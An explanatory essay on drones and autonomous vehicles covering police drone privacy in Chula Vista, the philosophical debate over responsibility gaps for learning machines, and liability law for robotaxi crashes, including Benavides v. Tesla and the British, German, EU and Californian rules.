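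The final rule may differ from the proposal. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the White House had been reviewing it since 10 July and that the US Government Accountability Office had found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. The FAA missed Congress's 7 December deadline, and the review was still under way the next morning, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

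### Police drones

SORA's targets for deaths and collisions don't cover what a drone's camera records. EASA explicitly excludes privacy from the method, although national authorities may consider it separately. A police drone could therefore meet every safety target while filming people unconnected to the emergency it is flying to.

Police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018. A drone takes off from a rooftop and often arrives before the officers, who can watch its video on the way. The department has reported that in about a fifth of its drone responses, the video showed that no patrol was needed. The video may also show officers that a supposed gun is a cigarette lighter, which could prevent a shooting.

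In 2024, Dhruv Mehrotra and Jesse Marx examined records for *WIRED* of nearly 10,000 of these flights, made between July 2021 and September 2023. An average flight passed over 13 census blocks and potentially exposed about 4,700 residents to the camera. In a city of some 275,000 people, that comes to roughly 170 possible exposures per resident over 27 months. This is an upper estimate of how often residents were filmed, since a camera does not record everyone it passes. About one flight in ten had no stated purpose and no emergency call that the reporters could match to it.

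Residents of poorer neighbourhoods had drones overhead more than others did. The department attributes this to where calls come from, which probably explains much of the difference. But the exposure may still be unfair, because most people under a flight path neither called the police nor were the reason for the call.

American law gives people limited protection from being watched from the air. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that police did not need a warrant to look into a greenhouse from a helicopter at 400 feet. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's use of planes that photographed most of the city and let police trace people's movements. A drone flight to one emergency resembles the helicopter case, but police could come closer to Baltimore's system if they searched thousands of stored drone recordings together.

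As safeguards, Chula Vista prohibits random drone patrols, tilts the camera towards the horizon on return flights and publishes a log of flights with their routes and stated reasons. In 2023 a California appeals court ruled that the city's drone footage is not automatically exempt from public-records law, after a local publisher requested a month of it.

The published log let reporters find the unexplained flights, so it has already provided some accountability. It does not show where the camera pointed or who later watched the video. An outside auditor with access to that information could check whether officers follow the rules, and the city could require the department to account for every flight without a matching call. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) lists emergency response among the uses that Part 108 could transform. If Part 108 makes such flights routine, many more cities will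 have to decide how long to keep the recordings and who may search them.

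## Whether autonomous machines leave a responsibility gap

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and in a single crash each can apply to a different party. Suppose a mechanic signs off a robotaxi's brakes without inspecting them. A dispatcher relies on the signature and sends the car out. The car detects a cyclist in good time but hits her because its brake pads are worn.

| Kind of responsibility | Meaning | Who has it in this crash |
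|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Having contributed to the outcome | The car, the mechanic and the dispatcher |
| Blameworthiness | Deserving blame for the outcome | The mechanic |
| Answerability | Owing an explanation of one's conduct to the people it affected | The dispatcher, as well as the mechanic |
| Accountability | Having to justify oneself to a body that can impose consequences | The company that runs the service, to its regulator |
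| Liability | Having a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty | The leasing firm that owns the car, if the law makes owners pay |

The dispatcher did nothing wrong, but the cyclist can still fairly ask why the car was on the road.

Philosophers who write about a responsibility gap mostly mean a harm for which blame seems fitting although no person meets the conditions for it. Kiener (2024) points out in *AI and Responsibility* that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but this leaves no gap because nobody thinks anyone should be.

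### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (2004) by Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel, which begins with ordinary objects. If someone burns down their house while using a candle normally, the fault is theirs, but if the candle explodes, the fault is the manufacturer's. Users learn what a product will do from its instructions, whether written or implied, and this transfers control of the product from the maker to the user.

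A machine that goes on learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagined a robot dog that discovers by trial and error that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. No engineer programmed the gallop, and the child's parents had no reason to expect it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for what a machine does only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it.
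2. The makers and users of a learning machine can neither predict nor control its particular acts.
3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for those acts.

Matthias supported the claim about prediction and control by describing how programming had changed. A conventional programmer writes every line of a program and can find and correct every mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in weights that nobody can read directly. If it also learns while in use, it has to make some mistakes, because it learns by trial and error. In his view, statistics do not help, because a manufacturer who knows that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance still cannot predict what one elevator will do on a given day.

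Robotaxis only partly fit this description. Their developers retrain the software centrally and can test each version before releasing it, so a car does not learn new behavior on the street as the robot dog did. But nobody can interpret the weights of its neural networks either, and the car may encounter situations that nobody tested.

### Sparrow's version for weapons

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, gave the argument its best-known form in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft makes no targeting error and has reasons for the attack, such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

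Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be blamed. The programmers may have been negligent, but if they warned the army of the machine's limits and the machine then made a choice they could not predict, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. An officer who orders artillery to fire accepts the risk of a stray shell. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer does not control the choice, and it would be unfair to punish them for it. Sparrow argues that the machine could deserve blame only if it could suffer under punishment in a way that could move us to sympathy. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war would still put a person at risk of dying.

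He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to answer for what they do. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for its deaths, he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

That last step does not apply to civilian life. No comparable principle requires a culprit for every road death, and Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. The comparison with parents is also weak for robotaxis, which have no values or aims of their own in Sparrow's sense. Companies also have more control over robotaxis than parents have over children, because they can test the vehicles before release, update them overnight and recall them.

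### Whether blame requires foresight

A drunk driver cannot predict whether he will hit anyone, but if he does, he deserves blame for it, because he knew he was taking a serious risk and could have stayed off the road. The maker of a learning machine can be at fault in the same way for releasing it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators without properly advertising their dangers, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for what an elevator does. But when a drunk driver kills someone, people usually blame him for the death as well as for driving drunk.

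This reply covers only makers who took an unreasonable risk. A sober and careful driver also knows that any trip could end in a death, but nobody thinks this knowledge alone makes the driver blameworthy.

Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, doubt that anyone can sort a neural network's errors into those its developers should have foreseen and those they could not. Developers start a network with random weights and train it on examples in random order, so they end up with one of a vast number of possible solutions. If nobody can sort the errors, the developers would have to be responsible for all of them or for none. But Søgaard and Stamatiou argue that human brains are just as hard to predict, so the problem lies in our ordinary idea of responsibility and technology has not opened a new gap.

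Their all-or-nothing choice depends on an unusually strict test. They count an event as foreseeable only if most people would consider it highly probable. By that test, a drunk driver's crash is unforeseeable too, because most drunk journeys end without one. People ordinarily judge negligence by whether a type of harm was a realistic possibility.

In one of their own examples, judges drew such a line. In *Palsgraf*, a 1928 New York case, a railway guard knocked a package from the arms of a passenger he was helping onto a train. The package contained fireworks, and the explosion toppled some scales, which injured a woman standing far away. Most of the judges rejected her claim because the guard could have foreseen damage to the package but not an injury to someone at that distance.

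Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, also think that knowledge and control are a "red herring", because evidence from cognitive science shows that people often act without either. They think the more serious problem is an imbalance of vulnerability. People who hold each other responsible can be hurt by reproach or lost trust, so they have a reason to take one another's complaints seriously that a machine lacks.

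### Shared control and organisations

Matthias looked for one person with enough control over the machine, but control may be spread among several people. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that automated cars and weapons collaborate with people who set their goals, supervise them and can switch them off, so those people are responsible. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) objects that this treats the machine too much like a partner, and argues that people are responsible for it because they use it as an instrument. For weapons, Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders can control whether a machine inflicts harm even if they do not make its decisions. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, similarly argues that responsibility should be shared across the whole chain of command.

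Sharing control can also make blame harder to assign, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. At Uber, the people who removed the second operator and the people who suppressed emergency braking could each say they had relied on the other group's precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, stress that bureaucracies and corporations produced this problem long before machines could learn, and that AI makes it worse by adding participants and opaque parts.

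One answer is to blame the company itself. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that an organisation is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and has the control to choose between them. Uber met those conditions. It could have compared its braking rules with its staffing plan, even though no employee had that job.

The traditional objection to blaming a corporation is that it has "no soul to blame and no body to kick". By Sparrow's test, it could not deserve blame any more than a robot could, because it cannot suffer. But blaming it can still have a point, because its directors can consider a criticism, admit that a policy was wrong and change it. A robotaxi cannot do this, but if software one day could, the case for excluding it from blame would weaken. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) cites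 Christian List's suggestion that AI systems might bear responsibility as organisations do.

If only the company is blamed, a fine may fall on shareholders and staff who had no part in the decision, while the manager who made it moves to another firm. Individuals at fault should be blamed as well as the organisation.

### Harms without a culprit

Other critics accept that nobody may be to blame for some harms but deny that this is a problem. Matthias's own starting point supports their view. He writes that if a technician steering a vehicle on Mars loses it in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

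Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made a similar comparison with bridges in 2016. A bridge may collapse even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, and people accept this if the risk of failure was as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that bridge engineering has established standards of reasonable care, whereas the standards for AI are still disputed. That dispute is a good reason to settle the standards, but it does not show that someone deserves blame whenever a machine causes harm.

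Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who believe in a responsibility gap to say when it occurs and why it matters. If someone was careless or malicious, that person is to blame and there is no gap; otherwise, the harm starts to look like any other accident. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that an unproblematic gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Champagne may be right about the word "gap", but Königs could stop using it and still argue that some harms caused by machines have no culprit and do not need one.

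*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard notes that people often cannot adequately explain their own decisions, for example because of unconscious bias, yet others still demand answers from them. People could still question designers and users after an accident and correct the machine for the future.

Those who argue that the gap exists can answer that a robotaxi is unlike a bridge because it does things for which a human driver would deserve blame. If it cuts across a cyclist's path, the event looks like a wrong. Critics can reply that the human driver would deserve blame for being careless, and that a machine is not careless in that sense, so its manoeuvre can look like a wrong even if nobody has committed one.

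### The retribution gap and three others

Even if nobody deserves blame, people may want to punish someone. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher called this mismatch the retribution gap. He warned that it could lead people to punish scapegoats or lose faith in the law, though he also saw an opportunity for those who want society to rely less on punishment. The moral crumple zone, in which blame falls on the nearest operator, is one form of scapegoating.

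*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) tested people's reactions to Sparrow's bombing case in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous system itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. Although these reactions do not show that anyone deserves punishment, they suggest that makers may escape blame they deserve because the public directs it at the machine. This danger receives less attention than scapegoating.

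Danaher later argued that some gaps are welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers decisions in which every option sacrifices something morally important, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare a doctor the guilt. But somebody still has to choose the rule the machine applies, so the burden shifts to that person, who may never meet the patients.

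Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has concentrated too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for a wrong | An avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient why the software reached its diagnosis |
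| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to the public | An agency whose contractor will not disclose how its program works |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, and their ability and motivation to fulfil it | A manager who considers only the benefits of a product |

The gaps need different remedies. Software that displayed its reasoning, as MYCIN did, would help the doctor but would not make the manager think about risks. Compensation could help a victim's family but still leave them with no explanation of the crash. The gap in active responsibility arises before anyone is hurt, so closing it can prevent harm.

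### Three crashes

A robotaxi with a sound safety case is travelling at 20 miles an hour when a child runs out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead. Even if the car responds in half a second and brakes hard, at 8 m/s², it needs about 9.5 metres to stop, so it hits the child. It could have stopped in time only if it had been travelling at about 13 miles an hour or less. If 20 was a reasonable speed for that street, nobody deserves blame, just as nobody would if a careful human had been driving.

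Kiener argues that many people are nevertheless answerable. He adapts a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener infers that people are answerable for any harm they helped to cause and had an obligation to guard against, even if they took every proper precaution. When a robotaxi causes harm, these people could include programmers, testers, safety consultants and executives, so he finds an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. But nobody can question all of them, and choosing a few would be arbitrary.

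David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, holds that the lorry driver is not answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement. It would be callous of the driver to ignore the dying child, but that does not settle whether he is answerable, since a bystander who did the same would be callous too. Still, the driver seems to owe the parents something the bystander does not, and Kiener's view explains this well. In the robotaxi's case, the parents probably need one full account from someone who knows what happened more than they need separate answers from forty employees.

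In a harder version of the case, a ball rolls into the road. A careful human would slow down, but the robotaxi does not. It had slowed for balls in thousands of tests, and nobody can find out why it failed this time. The argument for a culpability gap is strongest here, because a human driver who ignored the ball would deserve blame. If the testing was thorough, it would be unjust to single someone out for blame, and the developers' remaining duties are to explain what they know and to reduce the risk of a repeat.

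Suppose a manager knows that the safety case for the pedestrian crossing has too few tests from rainy nights. He releases the software anyway to meet a deadline, and a car fails to detect a pedestrian in the rain. Nobody could have predicted that particular failure, so Matthias's claim about prediction holds. The manager still deserves blame, because he knew there was too little evidence to rule out a dangerous failure rate and could have kept the cars off the road on rainy nights.

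The manager may share the blame with an executive who set the deadline and an engineer who knew that tests were missing but kept quiet. If those tests would have found nothing wrong, the manager is still to blame for taking the risk, but he is less clearly to blame for the death.

One company's self-driving car speeds up so that another company's can merge behind it, but the merging car also speeds up, to get in front. They reach the end of the merging lane side by side and collide, injuring a road worker. Neither company had found the problem in testing because human drivers nearly always gave way in time.

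Each design was necessary for the crash. On Kiener's view, both companies are answerable, and neither can use the other's contribution as an excuse. He follows Michael Zimmerman in rejecting the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people become involved.

Whether they deserve blame depends on what they could have done beforehand. Both knew that other driverless fleets used the same roads, so they could have proposed joint tests. If one refused to share the necessary information, it deserves more of the blame. If commercial secrecy or competition law stood in the way, a public authority may have been the only body able to arrange the tests.

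*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. The second term fits this crash because each company controlled its own cars, but nobody controlled how the two designs worked together. Giving someone a duty to run joint tests before the cars met would do more for road workers than looking for a culprit afterwards.

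### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check", volunteering to accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A robotaxi company's chief executive could do the same for its fleet. This partly answers Sparrow's complaint about unfairness to the officer, because the officer would have agreed to take responsibility.

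But consent does not create guilt. An innocent man who volunteers to serve a murderer's prison sentence does not become a murderer. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (Kiener, 2022) examined whether people can take responsibility simply by declaring it. Kiener now explains the effect of the declaration more modestly, holding that many people are already answerable for the harm, and that when one of them volunteers, it becomes fair for the victims to direct their questions to that person.

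*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) applies a related idea to medicine, where a radiologist may have to decide whether to defer to software that nobody can fully check. It uses Danaher's term "responsibilisation" for facing such a choice openly and taking responsibility for the result.

Paying for harm is also different from being to blame for it. In 2015 Volvo said that it would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Such a promise makes clear who will compensate victims, but it does not show that Volvo did anything wrong in a given crash, just as an insurer that pays for fire damage is not at fault for the fire. Payment does not remove blame either. The manager who skipped the rainy-night tests would be just as much to blame if his company compensated the pedestrian in full. A company that thought compensation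 settled the matter could come to treat deaths as an operating cost.

Accepting responsibility in advance is most useful when it creates duties that the volunteer can fulfil. An executive who has publicly accepted responsibility for a fleet has a reason to ask, before its release, how it performs on rainy nights, and would deserve blame for not asking. To fulfil this duty, the executive needs the authority to delay the release and access to the engineers' doubts. Without these, the executive would be a scapegoat for failures they could do little to prevent.

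## Who is liable when a machine causes harm

A cyclist who breaks her leg in a collision with a driverless taxi needs money for treatment and lost wages, whether or not anyone deserves blame for the crash. Liability law determines who has to pay her and what she has to prove first.

Suppose a Level 4 taxi turns across a cycle lane and knocks down a cyclist. The car had detected her but wrongly predicted that she would slow down. Her losses come to 100,000 in local currency, and a court would put 20% of the fault on her because she was riding at dusk without lights.

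### What the cyclist must prove

| Theory | What she must prove | The company's best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody owed her reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused her injury | Everyone involved was careful |
| Product liability | The car was defective and the defect caused her injury | The car was as safe as the law requires, even though it made an error |
| Strict liability for an activity | Operating the car caused her injury | Something else caused it |

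If a human driver turned across a cyclist's path without looking, negligence would be easy to prove. If a driverless taxi did the same, she would have to find a careless decision that somebody made earlier, such as releasing the software after too few tests near cycle lanes. She could sue that person's employer instead of the person, because employers are generally liable for negligence their staff commit at work.

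Under product liability law, even a careful maker has to pay for harm caused by a defective product. The problem can be a manufacturing defect, in which one unit departs from its design, or a design defect, which every unit shares. A maker can also be liable for inadequate warnings, but a warning to passengers would not have helped the cyclist.

Strict liability for an activity requires the least proof from the injured person. Whoever runs a driverless taxi pays for the injuries it causes, even if everybody was careful and the car had no defect.

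### Defects in learned software

If a driverless taxi runs an exact copy of the software its makers meant to install, a person it injures will find it hard to argue that it had a manufacturing defect. To prove a design defect, she usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the crash.

An injured cyclist's expert cannot find a faulty line of code, because the car's prediction came from a neural network's weights. The expert could replay the crash in the developer's simulator and vary the cyclist's speed and position. If the car gives way in 999 of 1,000 variations, the company will say that any design makes rare errors. If it gives way in only 600, the cyclist has a much better case, but she must still show that a better design was possible. Retraining the network on more cyclists might make it worse at predicting pedestrians, so a fair comparison takes many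 more tests.

The company holds the logs, the simulator and the earlier software versions. The expert's work could cost more than the 100,000 at stake, so even a good claim may not be worth bringing.

A software fix made after a crash can suggest that a better design existed, but US federal courts generally do not admit later repairs as proof of a defect, because that could discourage companies from making them. California state courts do admit them in strict product liability cases.

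The law professor William Widen and Philip Koopman have proposed judging liability by how the car drove, so that nobody would need to examine the network. If a human driver would be negligent for turning across a cyclist the way the taxi did, the company would be liable. The motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson sued General Motors on a similar theory in 2018 after a test car moved into his lane, but the parties settled before a court ruled. The approach suits ordinary driving errors. It would help less if the taxi's laser sensors could have detected a cyclist whom no human could have seen, because a careful human driver would have hit her too.

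### One crash under four sets of rules

| Law | Who pays her | What she must prove | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The taxi's insurer | The car caused the accident while driving itself | Insurance rule in force; authorisation scheme planned for 2027 |
| Germany | The vehicle's keeper, through its insurer | The vehicle's operation caused her injury | In force |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The maker of the car or its software | Defect, damage and causation, with help from presumptions | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
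| California | The company that made or ran the taxi | Negligence, or a defect that caused her injury | In force |

In Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the cyclist does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The vehicle's insurer pays her 80,000, after the reduction for her own share of the fault, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

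The other parts of the British scheme come from a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission (2022), which Parliament largely followed in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or developer, submits the vehicle for approval and is responsible for how it drives. If nobody in the vehicle is expected to take over, as in the taxi, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

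In a car that may signal a human to take over, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, they are immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or careless driving. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and loading, and must take over when the car gives a proper signal. The Law Commissions rejected a duty to react to sirens or a burst tyre without such a signal, because they thought it too much to expect of somebody who may lawfully stop watching the road.

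The insurance rule has been in force since 2021, but it covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as self-driving. The government aims to bring the authorisation scheme fully into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, a cyclist injured in a self-driving vehicle trial may have to rely on negligence or the older law on defective products.

Germany reaches a similar result by holding the vehicle's keeper liable, meaning the person or company that runs it on its own account. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes the keeper strictly liable for injuries that arise from the vehicle's operation, unless the cause was force majeure. The 2021 law on autonomous driving kept this rule, which long predates automation, and doubled the maximum total compensation for deaths and injuries in one accident to €10 million when the autonomous system was driving.

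That law also requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor is liable only for their own fault, and the keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor too. If a supervisor had carelessly approved the turn, the cyclist could also sue the supervisor, but she would have little reason to, because the keeper's insurer already owes her the €80,000.

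The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives an injured person a separate claim against the maker. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly treats software as a product. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* says the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A self-driving taxi that entered service before then stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it so much that it counts as a new product. Germany's version took effect on the directive's 9 December deadline, as Hesse (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, and makers there can now be liable for harm from faulty software or missing security updates.

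Mondaq's *Defective by Design* explains that claimants must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. But once the cyclist shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the car was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

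The directive also helps if the claimant gets the evidence but nobody can make sense of it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. Results from the simulator could be enough to show this, and the company would then have to disprove it. The company can still escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove that defence. Companies will probably use it for situations that nobody had imagined, but it should fail for a cyclist in a cycle lane, which is easy to foresee.

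**California** has no special compensation rule for driverless cars. Asche (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, expects American courts to rely on ordinary product liability while there is no federal standard. California makes a design defect easier to prove than many other states do. Under a 1978 decision of its supreme court, once a claimant shows that a product's design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The state also requires driverless-car companies to show that they can pay at least $5 million in damages.

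Most such claims end in settlements. If the cyclist settles for the full $80,000 and her lawyer takes a third, she keeps about $53,000 before other costs.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The most important American verdict so far concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that requires the driver to watch the road at all times. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

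In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Insurance Journal (2026) calls the verdict the first by a federal jury over such a crash.

| Part of the award | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Compensation for both victims' losses | 129.0 |
| Tesla's 33% share | 42.6 |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | 200.0 |
| Total owed by Tesla | 242.6 |

McGee had settled with the victims' side earlier. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

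The claimants argued that the car should have limited where Autopilot could operate, used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in July. The claimants had sued more than five years earlier, in April 2021, according to CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*.

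In *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups argue in Tesla's defense that ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect the missing features, that no car of the time would have prevented the crash, and that the driver, McGee, overrode the system by pressing the accelerator. They also warn that a maker could now reduce its liability by leaving out driver assistance altogether.

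The point about the accelerator is the strongest, because it raises doubt about whether Autopilot caused the crash. The point about expectations is weaker. In 2017 Cadillac began selling a system that had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped freeways, so two of the three features were already possible. Florida's test also covers reasonably foreseeable use, and given the research on supervision, it is foreseeable that drivers will stop watching a system that usually works.

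The punitive damages are more vulnerable. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. If the cap is based on Tesla's $42.6 million share, it is $127.7 million, and the total award falls to about $170 million. Judge Bloom based the cap on the full $129 million, which leaves the $200 million punitive award well under it. In a similar case in 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to let the claimant seek punitive damages from Tesla. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the verdict or reduce the award, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports.

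The same article reports that Tesla told the claimants certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher later recovered the data. The trial judge later sanctioned the company for "willful" violations. American courts already had broad powers to order disclosure, but the claimants needed outside technical help to discover that evidence was missing. The European presumption of a defect gives companies another reason to comply with disclosure orders, but only if someone notices that they have withheld evidence.

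### Later settlements

Tesla has since settled two cases over deaths, including the first known pedestrian death linked to its automation. In 2023, a Model Y using Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that still requires supervision, struck and killed Johna Story, 71, on an Arizona highway. She had left her car to direct traffic around an earlier crash caused by sun glare. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reported the settlement in July but not its terms.

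The other concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck on a California freeway. Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading and allowed the case to go to trial, but Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

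Tesla did better in a dispute with its customers. In October 2026, an appeals court threw out an order that had let California buyers bring class action claims over Tesla's self-driving promises (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026).

### With and without a driver

In a driver-assistance case, the company can blame the driver, whom the law still treats as in control. In a recent Texas crash, a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Much of the argument in such cases is about what the driver believed and whether the maker's advertising and warnings encouraged that belief.

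In the cyclist's case against the taxi company, there is no driver to share the liability. If the jury in *Benavides* had also assigned McGee's 67% share to Tesla, Tesla would have owed $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million. Advertising matters much less in the cyclist's case because the cyclist did not rely on it. The evidence will mostly concern the taxi company's testing, operating limits and remote staff. If a remote assistant wrongly tells a car to pass a school bus and the car hits a child, the company, as the assistant's employer, will usually be liable for the mistake.

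The size of the *Benavides* award is a poor guide to what a driverless crash will cost. Companies have tended to settle claims over serious crashes. Cruise, for example, reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the woman its car dragged in San Francisco.

### Who gets the traffic ticket

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the form required a human driver. Parking tickets can still be issued because they go to the vehicle's registered owner. San Francisco gave Waymo's cars 589 parking tickets in 2024, with fines totaling about $65,000.

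Since 1 July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777 has allowed an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law to issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Asche gives illegal U-turns and passing a stopped school bus as examples of violations. The statute sets no fine, but notices go to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can use them when deciding whether to restrict a company's permit. Texas instead treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for the purposes of traffic law.

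The penalties that work on human drivers do not transfer easily to a fleet. A fine of a few hundred dollars and the risk of losing a licence matter to most people, but fines of $65,000 a year matter little to a company worth billions. Offence counts are also misleading, because a fleet drives so much more than a person. A human who runs a red light once in 100,000 miles may do so once in eight years. At the same rate, a fleet would do it 333 times over the 33.3 million miles that Waymo drove in California in one quarter. Suspending the fleet's permit after a dozen offences, as many countries do with human licences, would make little sense, but 333 notices from one type of intersection would reveal a fault that somebody should fix.

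In Britain, if an authorised self-driving car drives in a way that would be criminal for a human, a regulator deals with the company behind the car and concentrates on preventing a repeat. Prison for dangerous driving punishes a person's choice to drive badly, and often nobody at the company made such a choice. This weakens the objection critics may raise, that the approach is too lenient because a human who killed someone by driving that way could go to prison.

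The 2024 Act reserves criminal punishment for dishonesty about safety. Companies and their senior managers can be convicted of giving regulators false information or withholding information, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured. American prosecutors have pursued similar dishonesty under general law. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report about the San Francisco crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, but no court convicted it for how its car drove.

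### Strict liability or fault

The best argument for strict liability is that it gives operators the right incentives even when fault is hard to prove. Suppose a company could prevent 30 injuries a year, each costing the victim $100,000, by spending $2 million a year on better prediction near cycle lanes. Under strict liability, it would save $3 million in compensation, so it would make the change. Under a fault rule, if only half the victims could prove their cases, it would save only $1.5 million, so it would be better off financially leaving the hazard in place.

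A strictly liable operator also has a reason to avoid unnecessary miles, such as driving empty cars around busy districts. In negligence cases, courts rarely consider whether a careful journey was worth making.

The main objection is that liability could deter the development of safer technology. Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor argued in 2012 that automated cars would shift liability from drivers to manufacturers, which could discourage companies from making them even if they were safer overall. Strict liability adds to the burden because the operator also pays for accidents that nobody could reasonably have avoided.

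How much strict liability would burden a fleet depends on how safe its cars are. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people over some distance and are legally at fault for 50 of those injuries. Under strict liability, a fleet with 80% fewer injuries would pay for all 20 it caused, which is still less than half of the 50 that human drivers would pay for. A fleet that was only 10% safer would pay for 90. Strict liability would therefore barely hinder a fleet with Waymo's injury record, but it could keep out one that was only marginally safer than human drivers, the kind that the RAND study supported releasing early. Without strict liability, though, victims would have to pay for injuries that weren't legally the fleet's fault.

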